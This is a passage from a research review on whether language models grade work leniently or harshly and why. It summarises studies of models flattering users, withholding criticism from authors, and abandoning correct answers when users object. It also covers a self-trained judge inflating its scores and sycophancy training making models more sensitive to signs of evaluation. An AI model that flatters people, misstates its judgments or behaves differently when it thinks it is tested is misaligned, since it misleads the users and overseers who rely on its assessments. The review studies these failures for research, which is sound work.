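### Essays

Essay scoring provides the clearest evidence that models can grade more harshly than humans. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on three large collections of human-marked essays. One prompt named only the qualities to be scored, and another included the full rubric. In all 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt, the model's average score was below the human average.

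The gap varied widely. On essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, marked from 1 to 6, Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubric was only 0.05 points too harsh. GPT-OSS-120B was 0.68 points too harsh with the same rubric and 1.47 without it.

The models were harshest about errors that are easy to see. On essays by people learning English, marked from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt scored grammar 1.04 points too low and spelling and other conventions 1.05 too low, but cohesion only 0.12 too low. On another collection, it scored content 0.18 points too high. This is roughly what we would expect if the models miss some faults, since a grammatical mistake is visible in a single sentence but a weak argument takes more work to find.

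The human raters may also have made allowances that the models didn't. The prompts didn't give the writers' age or first language, and Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models may have held learners to the standard of an ideal native speaker. If so, some of the severity comes from a difference in standards, and describing the writers in the prompt might reduce it.

These results count against the idea that training as an assistant makes a model generous at every task. All five models were trained to follow instructions, and all were harsh on average. The training could still have had a smaller effect, since the models might have been even harsher without it.

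Studies of university work are less clear. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models mark 67 Italian psychology essays from one course. The models agreed poorly with the human marks and tended to score coherence too high, but the sample was small. A later study, *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), found that agreement depended on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a model's average leniency in one course is a weak guide to its leniency in another.

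A model's severity and its agreement with human graders also need separate checks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit with more than 100,000 scoring events, points out that two raters can follow the same human marks equally closely while one is consistently harsher. In the audit's own data, however, agreement with people changed along with severity in four of five comparisons.

### Reluctance to use the ends of the scale

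Models avoided both ends of the scale when scoring a medical test. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models score 597 drawings of clocks, which doctors ask patients to make when checking for cognitive impairment. The sample included about 100 drawings for each score from 0 to 5.

GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and it gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that deserved one. It also gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, so it was able to use the top score. Showing it 30 scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst.

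The same reluctance to give extreme scores may explain some of the peer-review results, where weak papers gained more than two points and strong ones lost about a third of a point. But it can't explain why judges pass failed agents, because a pass-or-fail verdict has no middle score. Judges don't always avoid extremes on graded scales either. When Sun and colleagues asked judges to rate how well a successful agent's actions had matched the user's intention, the judges tended to give the top rating almost regardless of the run.

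Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reluctance may come from preference tuning. Human raters tend to avoid extreme scores, and a model trained on their preferences might learn to do the same. That would be a side effect of training on human approval that doesn't involve flattery. However, the researchers didn't compare a model's scores before and after preference tuning.

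## Flattering the author versus applying a lower standard

A model that has learned to praise users could overrate a weak essay in two ways. It might praise the essay only when the author asks, and give it a low mark when the request comes from a program. Or it might rate the essay highly whoever asks. The author gets a flattering reply in both cases, but only the second directly inflates marks in anonymous grading, where the essay has no name on it.

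A test in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) isolates flattery of the author. The prompt describes a person who has baked a cake and wants to know how it tasted, and it gives the taster's real opinion as a rating from 1 to 5 stars. The model only chooses what to tell the baker. If it picks kinder words than the rating justifies, a low standard for cakes can't be the reason, because the prompt supplied the rating. When a model grades an essay, it isn't given a rating, so researchers have to vary what they tell the model about the author and see whether the score changes.

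### The ownership effect and the shift in standard

The ownership effect is the difference between a model's score for a text said to be the user's own and its score for the same text with no author named. The shift in standard is the change, after training, in the score a model gives to the same text with no author named. With S for the average score over a set of texts:

ownership effect = S(user is the author) − S(no author named)

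shift in standard = S(no author named, after training) − S(no author named, before training)

In an invented example, a developer has a model score the same 100 essays out of ten before and after training on warm replies:

| | No author named | User is the author | Ownership effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| After training | 5.2 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Scores for users' own essays rose by 2.0 points. A lower standard accounts for 0.2 of that, and the growth of the ownership effect from 0.5 to 2.3 accounts for the other 1.8. If training had instead produced scores of 7.0 for anonymous essays and 7.5 for users' own, users would have seen the same 7.5. But the standard would have dropped by 2.0 points, and a teacher using the model to mark anonymous essays would have given everyone two extra points.

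A shift as small as 0.2 may also be noise. If the change in an individual essay's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% margin on the average for 100 essays is about 0.2 points either way. The top of the scale can also make the ownership effect seem to shrink as anonymous scores rise, because a model that gives anonymous essays 9.5 out of 10 can't have an ownership effect above 0.5.

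Neither quantity measures whether the scores are right. If the essays deserve a 4, the model was already a point too generous before training. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a real case of high scores without a named author. Two models reviewed the text of anonymised papers, and their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. An ownership effect can't easily explain the models' scores, but we also can't tell whether their standard shifted, because there are no scores from before training to compare.

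Existing tests come close to measuring the ownership effect. Sharma and colleagues' 2023 experiment varied the stated author but compared the tone of comments rather than scores. One of the four tests in *Syco-bench*, a benchmark for flattery and deference, compares how a model judges the same idea when it is credited to the user and when it is credited to someone else. This only approximates the ownership effect, which compares the user's idea with one that has no named author.

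### The same dispute with the sides swapped

The clearest evidence that models favour the user comes from Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning, and put both people's accounts in every prompt. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one they labelled as the user's. A model that judged the dispute on its content would take the same person's side each time.

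GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with a given person were 9.3 higher on average when that person was the user, which multiplies the odds by more than 10,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the difference was 16.1. GPT-4.1 did lean against the user in a minority of disputes.

Instructions to be fair did not fix this. Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 under every instruction. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other person by 5.9.

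Showing the models a verdict from a copy of themselves that didn't know which person was the user reduced the bias much more. Some bias remained, though. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the gap doesn't establish this, because a model that combined the copy's verdict with its own lean towards the user would produce the same gap.

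### A user's objection and a judge's choice

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared models in the roles of assistant and judge. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and gave their reasoning. The researchers paired each answer with a conflicting answer from another model, also with reasoning. In the conversational version, the model received the conflicting answer and its reasoning as the user's next message. In the judging version, the same model received both arguments in one prompt and picked the more accurate one.

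Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often in the conversation, though for two of them the overall difference was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. The table shows how often three of the models adopted the rival answer:

| Model | Own answer right, user objects | Own answer right, side by side | Own answer wrong, user objects | Own answer wrong, side by side |
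|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |

In signal-detection terms, adopting a correct rival answer is a hit and adopting a wrong one is a false alarm. Llama 4 Maverick distinguished good objections from bad ones about equally well in both settings, with a d′ of 0.87 in conversation and 0.79 as a judge. But its threshold for accepting the rival argument was far lower in conversation, with a c of −0.43 against 0.26. So conversation seems to have made the model agree more readily, with little effect on its ability to tell which argument was better. GPT-4.1's threshold was also lower in conversation, and its d′ was somewhat lower too (0.70 against 0.85).

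The wording of the objection had an even larger effect. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", with the letter of the rival answer, the models gave way 84.5% of the time on average. When a more formal message presented the rival answer, also without an argument, they gave way 24.1% of the time. Tone may not explain the whole gap, because the formal message also included an instruction to consider the earlier analysis.

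These results make it plausible that a model can flatter people in conversation and still judge reasonably well. But the conversation and the judging prompt differ in more than their audience; for instance, the rival argument always comes last in the conversation. The questions also had known answers, and Kim and Khashabi did not test whether models overrate users' essays or plans.

### A neutral verdict and the reply to the author

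Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compared what models write about a person with what they write to that person, using 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. To get a neutral verdict on each post, they asked seven models to comment on the narrator's actions, using five wordings of the request, and took the majority view. To get a reply to the narrator, they sent the models the same post as a user's message with no instruction. GPT-4.1 then labelled whether each response implied that the narrator had acted wrongly, regardless of its tone.

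Llama 3.3 70B found the narrator at fault in 175 of the 200 posts, but didn't convey that judgment in its reply to the author for 81 of them (46.3%). It changed its verdict in the other direction on only one post. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of withheld criticism, at 52 of 188 posts (27.7%), and never changed its verdict in the other direction.

These figures also show that a strict standard doesn't prevent flattery. On the neutral prompt, Llama was the second strictest of the seven models, but it withheld criticism from authors most often. Anyone who tested it only on the neutral prompt would have missed the flattery.

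Part of the gap may come from the instructions. The neutral prompt asked for comments on the narrator's actions, but the author's message contained only the post, so a model could have responded to the story without assessing those actions. Newer models may also be more even-handed, since Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash showed almost no overall leniency towards the user in a similar comparison by Isley and colleagues.

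Li and colleagues then added a system prompt that described the user's recent mood. Loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points on average, and distress raised it by 10.3. The researchers think models treat such moods as signs of vulnerability. But joy also raised it, by 7.8 points, so mentioning any feeling may account for more than half of the effect of loneliness.

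The models often avoided a verdict rather than reversing it. This was clearest in a second set of posts, where people shared unpopular opinions. When GPT-4o's neutral verdict was disagreement, telling it that the author was distressed made it 57.9 points more likely to take no position, though this figure rests on only about 38 posts. A grader that has to give a number can't avoid a verdict. These experiments don't show whether it would give the same mark as before or a higher one to avoid criticising.

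### Rewriting the request in the third person

If models flatter the person they are talking to, taking that person out of the request should reduce the flattery. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) tested this by rewriting first-person requests for advice in the third person. The first three rows of the table cover posts whose authors most human commenters judged to be at fault. They show how much more often than people, in percentage points, the model validated the author's feelings, avoided clear guidance or accepted the author's framing. The last row shows how often the model told both parties to a conflict that they were not in the wrong, when the researchers presented the conflict from each side.

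| | GPT-4o, first person | GPT-4o, third person | Llama 3.3 70B, first person | Llama 3.3 70B, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates feelings | +76 | +32 | +51 | +34 |
| Avoids clear guidance | +87 | +43 | +44 | +30 |
| Accepts the framing | +34 | +41 | +40 | +44 |
| Clears both sides | 40% | 35% | 67% | 68% |

Rewriting made the models less comforting and more direct, but they accepted the author's framing slightly more often. It hardly changed the verdicts in the last row, although Cheng and colleagues describe this form of sycophancy as increasing overall. The benefit also depended on the data, as GPT-4o's rate of accepting the framing fell by 16 points on a set of statements with doubtful assumptions.

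The verdicts in the last row suggest flattery isn't the only reason models side with users. A model that clears both people when neither is speaking to it may believe whichever account it reads. If a model trusts the herb-delivery plan's forecast for this reason, removing the author from the prompt wouldn't help, but adding independent evidence about the restaurants might.

Third-person wording can also change more than the audience. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which used models to simulate survey respondents, gives three possible reasons why this wording changes the models' answers. The model may be less inclined to treat the question as a test, have less reason to agree with the user, or switch from playing a person to predicting what people would say. The experiments couldn't distinguish between these reasons.

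### Kind words and accurate scores

A warm reply can come with an accurate score. An assistant could tell the herb-delivery plan's author that the weeks of work show, explain gently that the plan leaves out the van, and give it a 3. Critical comments can also come with a generous score, as in GPT-5's reviews of conference papers, so researchers need to examine the score itself.

Gentle wording can't make up for leaving out a fault, though. If the reply never mentions the van, the author doesn't learn about the problem. *FIGS* (2026), a scoring guide meant to detect sycophancy without penalising empathy, deals with this by looking for the most user-favouring sentence that the user could send to someone else. In one of its examples, a kiln has cracked and the user wants a newsletter to say that the firing "went as planned". Supplying that sentence counts against the assistant even if it also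 offers an honest alternative.

### When it isn't clear who is listening

A developer might carelessly write "score my draft" in a judge prompt. Only a program will read the score, so there is nobody to flatter, but the word "my" can still affect it. After training, the model in the invented example would give the average essay 7.5 instead of 5.2. If every prompt contains the phrase and the effect is the same for each essay, the ranking doesn't change. The error matters more when the model compares "my draft" with someone else's, because an ownership effect of 2.3 would put a draft worth 5.0 ahead of a rival worth 7.0. Deleting the word is safer than telling the model to ignore it, because such instructions worked badly for Christian and Mazor.

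A grader whose comments a student will read has an audience other than the user. To test whether this audience affects the mark, a researcher could have the model grade the same work twice, once telling it that the student will read the comments and once telling it that only an examiner will. A developer can also ask for the mark first and the comments in a separate step, much as Isley and colleagues had models settle on a judgment before softening the wording. Asking for the comments first is riskier, because the model then predicts the mark partly from the encouraging words it has just written.

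An author's anxiety may be a good reason to phrase criticism carefully, but it isn't a reason to raise the score, because it isn't evidence of the paper's quality. The results on mood make a higher score plausible, though they come from moral advice to users rather than reviews of papers. A researcher who finds that mentioning the anxiety raises the score should also try describing the author as cheerful. If that raises the score just as much, the cause is probably the added personal detail rather than sympathy.

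Flattery is hardest to detect when the prompt is neutral but the model still treats it as coming from the author. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to having someone to talk to. They trained base versions of Google's Gemma 2 as assistants, using a chat format that labelled the other party "John" instead of "user". The resulting models were about as sycophantic towards five other names as towards John. In the standard chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the model gave up correct answers 75% of the time, which rose to 85% when the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with conversational instructions. Strengthening similar features in the base model had no consistent effect.

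Developers usually send grading requests to chat models in the same format as a user's message, so the model has someone to reply to even when the prompt names no author. The model could treat that person as the essay's author, even if they are a developer with no stake in it. Cheng and colleagues saw signs of this with Qwen and DeepSeek, which sometimes addressed their replies to "you" even after the researchers had rewritten the request in the third person.

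This would distort both measurements. Suppose the scores of 5.0 and 5.2 in the example came from prompts saying that someone else wrote the essays, and that with a bare prompt the model treats a quarter of the essays as the user's own, both before and after training. The bare scores would be about 5.1 and 5.8, and the standard would seem to have fallen by 0.65 points instead of 0.2. Anyone using the bare prompt would still get inflated grades, but adding a line saying that the user didn't write the essay might remove most of the inflation. It couldn't do that if the standard had fallen.

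Researchers can check for this by adding a version of the prompt with that line, and by looking for phrases such as "your essay" in replies to the bare version. They should avoid describing the other author in any detail, because that can introduce another bias. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* found that models agreed much less with the same text when the prompt falsely attributed it to a person from China.

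## Whether training on praise makes a model a more lenient grader

No one appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a model on inflated feedback and then has it grade work with no author named. That would directly test whether training on praise makes a model grade more leniently. For now, the evidence comes from studies of related questions. They make some shift toward leniency plausible, mainly for essays, plans and other work without an answer key. They don't show that the shift would be large, and many of their results have explanations that don't involve praise.

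### Steering a grader towards optimism

The closest study changes a model's character without training it. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) had three open models grade short answers to school questions in science and English. During grading, they altered the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025). Lambert explains that a plain description of a trait is enough to find the matching direction among the activations.

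To find the direction for optimism, Wu and Henriksson collected replies that a model wrote under instructions to be optimistic, and others that it wrote under instructions to be pessimistic. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

v = average with the trait − average with its opposite

This is the difference-in-means method. During grading, the researchers added a multiple of v to the activations at one middle layer:

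new activations = old activations + α · v

Setting α to 2 pushes the model towards optimism, and −2 pushes it towards pessimism. Steering seven traits in both directions gave 14 versions of each model. Every version marked the same 4,500 answers, written by models in the role of students. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, with the direction that changed them most in brackets.

| Model | Score without steering | Largest rise | Largest fall |
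|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.760 | +0.029 (away from "evil") | −0.028 (towards "impolite") |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.709 | +0.023 (towards "optimistic") | −0.030 (towards "humorous") |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.525 | +0.233 (away from "evil") | −0.101 (away from "hallucinating") |

On a 3-mark question, the rise is less than 0.1 marks for the two Qwen models and about 0.7 marks for gpt-oss-20b. Steering towards "good" or "optimistic" made all three models grade more leniently, and steering towards "evil" or "impolite" made them grade more harshly.

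This supports the idea that leniency can spread from a model's general manner to its grading. The answers came from simulated students, so flattery of the user is an unlikely cause. The shift was also about the same for every type of student, which is what we would expect if the model's grading standard had changed.

The link to praise is weaker. One of the seven traits was "sycophantic", defined as agreeing with people and telling them what they want to hear, but it did not produce the largest rise in scores in any of the models. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards "hallucinating" raised its scores by 0.142, which looks more like a failure to detect errors than generous grading. None of the 14 versions was steered in a random direction, so some of the changes may be side effects of disturbing the model.

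Steering changed English scores 2.5 to 3 times as much as science scores. For Qwen3-4B, scores from the harshest and most lenient versions differed by 0.338 on a question about censorship but by only 0.021 on one about cell membranes. A tight marking scheme leaves a grader little room to be harsh or lenient, and business plans are rarely graded with one.

Prompting a judge to be sycophantic seems to have less effect than training. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) used system prompts to set a judge's sycophancy at eight different levels in debates between several models, and the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. But a debate judge chooses between rival answers, and being equally lenient towards all of them doesn't change which one it picks. The result is therefore weak evidence about a judge that scores one plan at a time.

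### A standard that moved during training

Steering affects a model only while someone applies it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a shift in a model's grading standard caused by training, though not by training on praise. A version of Llama 3 8B wrote answers, scored them out of 5, and then acted as a "meta-judge", picking the better of two judgments of the same answer. The researchers used these scores and choices to train the model in both answering and judging.

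The judge's average score for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds of training. It is fairly clear that this happened because the training rewarded generous marks. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second.

The judge didn't get worse at ranking, though. After the second round, when it named a winner, it agreed with GPT-4 about 12 percentage points more often on one test than a comparison model trained without the meta-judge. So a grader can become more lenient while getting better at telling good answers from bad, and a developer who checked only the rankings would have missed the leniency.

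Training on praise for users is a less direct influence on grading than the training in this case, since it doesn't reward high scores. But the case shows that a few rounds of training can greatly change how strictly a model grades.

### Praise for correct answers

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on praise and then tested its verdicts on people's work. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on 1,000 conversations in which a user suggests the greatest common divisor of two numbers and is always right. In one example, the user proposes 32 for 192 and 160, and the reply begins "Excellent work! Your reasoning is impeccable" before going through the steps.

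After this training, the model tended to confirm users' wrong answers too, even though every compliment in the training data was for correct work and so was not flattery by the usual definition. The 900 good business plans in the earlier example posed the same risk.

This matters more for grading than a change in tone, because a grader has to decide whether an answer is correct. But the answer always belonged to the user, and the model might have marked the same wrong answer as wrong if it had been in an anonymous batch.

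The training also mixed two behaviours, complimenting the user and saying the user is right. Wichers and colleagues separated them, partly by accident. They add an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour. If the model is told to give praise during training, the examples should give it less reason to learn to praise people unprompted. The researchers then remove the instruction and test the model.

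Instructions to praise the user made the trained model compliment people less often when they were wrong, but it still accepted their wrong answers. Most of the instructions stating that the user's solution was correct did make the model accept wrong answers less often.

If this holds for larger models, a developer could delete every "great job" from the training data and still get a lenient grader, as long as almost all the remaining replies are approving. However, the method is sensitive to wording. One instruction became much less effective when the researchers changed its first word from "Behave" to "Respond".

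Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used the same kind of data on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained the sycophantic models further with seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself, for example across several attempts at a question. Sycophancy usually grew, falling in only 12–42% of runs depending on the method. They left out runs in which the original training had failed to make a model sycophantic, so these figures don't show how reliably that training produces sycophancy. They do suggest that later training can't be relied on to remove it. The wrong answers in the test were again the user's own.

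### Is warmth to blame?

If training for warmth made models worse at tasks where nobody needs comforting, that would be a reason to expect the effects of training on praise to spread to other tasks too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with chat assistants, had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned the models on the rewritten conversations.

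The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and it was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady, so the extra errors were not simply due to a general loss of ability.

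To check whether warmth was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. This cold training raised error rates by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered them, by as much as 13 points.

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed the first study's conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argued that the study lacked a neutral control, meaning models trained on the same conversations with their original wording. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models on both the original and the warm replies. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on four tests based on the same sources as the first study's.

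| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, original wording | Llama 3.1 8B, warm | Qwen3 8B, original wording | Qwen3 8B, warm | DeepSeek-R1, original wording | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

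The warm version did worse than the neutral one in four of the 12 comparisons, better in seven and the same in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mostly from training on conversations that differ from the test questions.

Neither study compared warm replies with both cold replies and the original ones. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that warm replies did more harm than cold ones, which could mean that warmth hurts or that coldness helps. Shi and colleagues showed that warm replies did no more harm than the originals, but the originals came from ChatGPT and may already have been fairly warm. Shi and colleagues also used smaller models and nearly ten times as many conversations. Their sycophancy test left little room for an increase, since Llama 3.1 8B gave the sycophantic answer 96% of the time before any fine-tuning.

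Shi and colleagues' other experiment is less favourable to warmth. They trained the models on 4,803 examples closer to the test tasks, with replies that were either all warm or varied in tone to suit the subject, such as direct for mathematics and firm when a user was seeking agreement. On the honesty test, the three models lost 23, 9 and 13 points after training on the warm replies. After training on the varied replies, the first lost 8, the second gained 20 and the third lost 6. Firm replies may differ from warm ones in content as well as tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, but it suggests that training a model to be warm all the time can make it less honest.

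Neither study provides much evidence about leniency. Getting a country's capital wrong is an error that favours nobody. Accepting a user's false belief is closer to lenient grading, but the model then has a user to please, which a grader does not. The warm rewrites were also meant to keep the content of the replies, so they didn't teach the models to call weak work good. If warmth does lower accuracy, the safer prediction is that a warm grader would be too harsh more often as well as too lenient more often.

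### Praise and agreement inside the model

Some of the evidence against broad transfer comes from models' internal activations. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used the difference-in-means method to find separate directions for praising the user, agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one. To find the praise direction, they subtracted the average activations for replies without a compliment from the average for replies with a compliment such as "You are fantastic".

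They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. At 0.2, a push of one unit along the praise direction moves the activations a fifth of a unit along the agreement direction. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (about 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (about 0.07).

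Directions can differ without working independently, so the researchers also tested them by steering the models. Steering along the praise direction produced more compliments but barely changed how often the model agreed with true or false claims. Steering towards false agreement left the rate of compliments about the same. This fits the Gemma 2B result, in which praise fell but acceptance of wrong answers did not.

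Training on praise could still affect grading. The compliments in this study were addressed to the user, and the researchers didn't separate deserved compliments from undeserved ones. Rating someone's work also differs from telling them "You are fantastic", and nobody has measured how close the direction for rating lies to the directions for praise or agreement. Training can also change two separate habits at once if the data contains both, as real feedback usually does. For example, "this is a strong plan" is both a compliment and a judgment of the work.

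A later study, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether deferring to users' mistaken claims about facts and giving positive feedback on their work depend on some of the same weights. It looked for weights that helped Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B defer to such claims. It then set 1,000 of these weights, out of billions, to zero and checked whether feedback became less positive. For comparison, it zeroed 1,000 similar weights chosen at random, and separately tried a "reflective" prompt that warned against sycophancy.

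| | Original model | Targeted weights removed | Random weights removed | Reflective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, yields to the user's claim | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama, positivity of feedback | 49.4% | 49.9% | 54.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, yields to the user's claim | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% | 48.3% |
| Qwen, positivity of feedback | 42.2% | 47.9% | 45.9% | 29.1% |

Removing the targeted weights made both models defer less but didn't make their feedback less positive. The prompt made Qwen's feedback much less positive but barely reduced its deference. These results suggest that giving way on facts and giving positive feedback have at least partly separate causes.

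The feedback test was too weak to answer the question, however. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 22 arguments, 28 poems and 74 mathematics answers, and removing random weights shifted Llama's result by 5 points. If 50% is neutral, as in the 2023 test by Sharma and colleagues, Llama had no excess positivity to remove. The reflective prompt also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

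In the same study, researchers told four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim shifted the answers towards it by a similar amount in both cases. Models can therefore defer to an unsupported claim even when there is nobody to please. A grader with this weakness could accept the herb-delivery plan's sign-up forecast just because it appears in the prompt, and training it to praise people less might not help.

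Training on sycophancy doesn't seem to make a model behave much worse in general, either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to side with users' opinions, for example on politics. Measures of wider misbehaviour, such as lying about facts or complying with harmful requests, rose by less than 5 percentage points. But none of the tests involved judging anyone's work, and a model can grade too leniently without misbehaving in these other ways.

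### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody has yet varied how generous the feedback in training data is while holding its tone and length fixed, and then measured anonymous grades. A university group with access to open models could run this experiment.

To build the training data, the researchers would collect, say, 3,000 essays, programs and plans that users present as their own. Half would be good and half weak, because inflated and accurate feedback on good work are almost the same. For each piece, the researchers would write six comments, giving an inflated, an accurate and a harsh verdict in both a warm and a plain style. All six would have the same length and mention the same faults, which would produce six matched training sets.

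For the herb-delivery plan, an accurate but warm comment might say that the weeks of work show, but that the plan isn't ready because it leaves out the cost of the van. An inflated but plain comment would say that the plan is ready for investors, with the cost of the van still to be added. Both comments mention the van so that training doesn't teach the model to overlook faults. Real flattery often leaves faults out, so a seventh set could leave them out too, to show how much difference this makes.

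None of the comments would contain a score or mention grading. If they did, the training would teach the model a marking scale directly, and the result would not show whether training on praise makes it grade more leniently.

People should check that each set is as generous as intended. They could use Vennemeyer and colleagues' five-point rubric for sycophantic praise, which covers exaggerated claims of originality and praise that takes the place of needed criticism. Relying on a model for this check would be risky, because GPT-5.4 was mediocre at spotting overpraise with the same rubric.

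**The comparison.** Every trained model would grade the same new work with no author named. The main result is a difference between two trained models:

effect of inflated feedback = S(no author named, after inflated set) − S(no author named, after accurate set)

Suppose the original model gives a set of essays an average of 5.0 out of ten, the model trained on accurate feedback gives them 5.3, and the model trained on inflated feedback gives them 6.1. The effect of inflation is 0.8 points, the difference between the two trained models. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a rise of 1.1 points, but 0.3 of that came from training on feedback of any kind, which is the problem Shi and colleagues raised.

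The test needs work whose quality doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as essays scored by several people, programs with hidden tests, and plans with faults that the researchers planted. The work should cover the whole range of quality, so that researchers can distinguish leniency from avoidance of extreme scores. Wu and Henriksson's results suggest that grades for essays and plans would shift more than grades for programs. If grades for programs shifted just as much, that would suggest a broader change than lower standards on matters of taste.

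**The prompts.** Each piece would appear in a bare prompt, in one that says someone else wrote it, and in one that says it is the user's own. This separates a lower standard from a larger ownership effect. The model would also judge in three formats:

- Single scores show a general rise most clearly.
- Pairs would hide an equal rise for both items, but they could show whether training leads the model to prefer a confident, weak plan to a dry, sound one.
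- Rubrics with pass-or-fail items would give separate error rates for points the work covers and points it misses.

The researchers would separately ask the model to list the work's faults. They could also give it a complete list of faults and then ask for a score. If the scores are still too high, the model has a lower standard, but if they return to normal, it had been missing the faults.

The wording of the grading prompt has to stay fixed across the trained models, because it can have a large effect on leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs that were all at least 92.7% accurate but differed widely in leniency. Moving from a basic prompt to the longest one reduced the study's leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Testing each model with both a short and a detailed prompt would show whether the detailed one removes the effect of praise.

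*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, includes two prompts that would be useful for comparison. One casts the judge as a supportive teacher who rewards effort, and the other as a highly critical reviewer who lowers the score when unsure. Giving both to the original model would show whether training on praise affects grading more or less than a sentence or two of instructions. Giving the critical prompt to the trained models would show whether a developer can undo the effect simply by changing the prompt.

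The requests should also look like ordinary grading jobs. Baek and colleagues found that sycophancy training made three of four models significantly more sensitive to signs that they were being evaluated, so a model could grade differently in an obviously artificial test than in normal use.

Testing models of three sizes from one family, such as 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters, would show whether the effect shrinks as models improve. The researchers should train each version about five times, because a difference between two single runs could be chance. They should also repeat the experiment with preference tuning, training some models on pairs where the inflated comment is preferred to the accurate one and others on pairs where the accurate comment is preferred. The effects of preference tuning tend to spread further than those of supervised fine-tuning, so finding no effect with fine-tuning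 alone wouldn't rule out an effect from preference tuning, the method researchers most often suspect.

Lambert notes that fine-tuning can accidentally shift a model's traits and that persona vectors can help monitor such shifts, so they would be a useful addition. If training on inflated feedback moved models along the "optimistic" direction, and the models that moved furthest also became the most lenient, that would suggest how the training leads to leniency.

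Different results would favour different explanations:

| Result after training on inflated feedback | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Scores rise by a similar amount whoever the author is, even when the model has the list of faults | Praise for users lowers the grading standard |
| Scores rise only for the user's own work | The model learns to flatter authors but keeps its standard |
| Scores rise with the bare prompt, but not when it says someone else wrote the work | The model treats whoever sends the request as the author |
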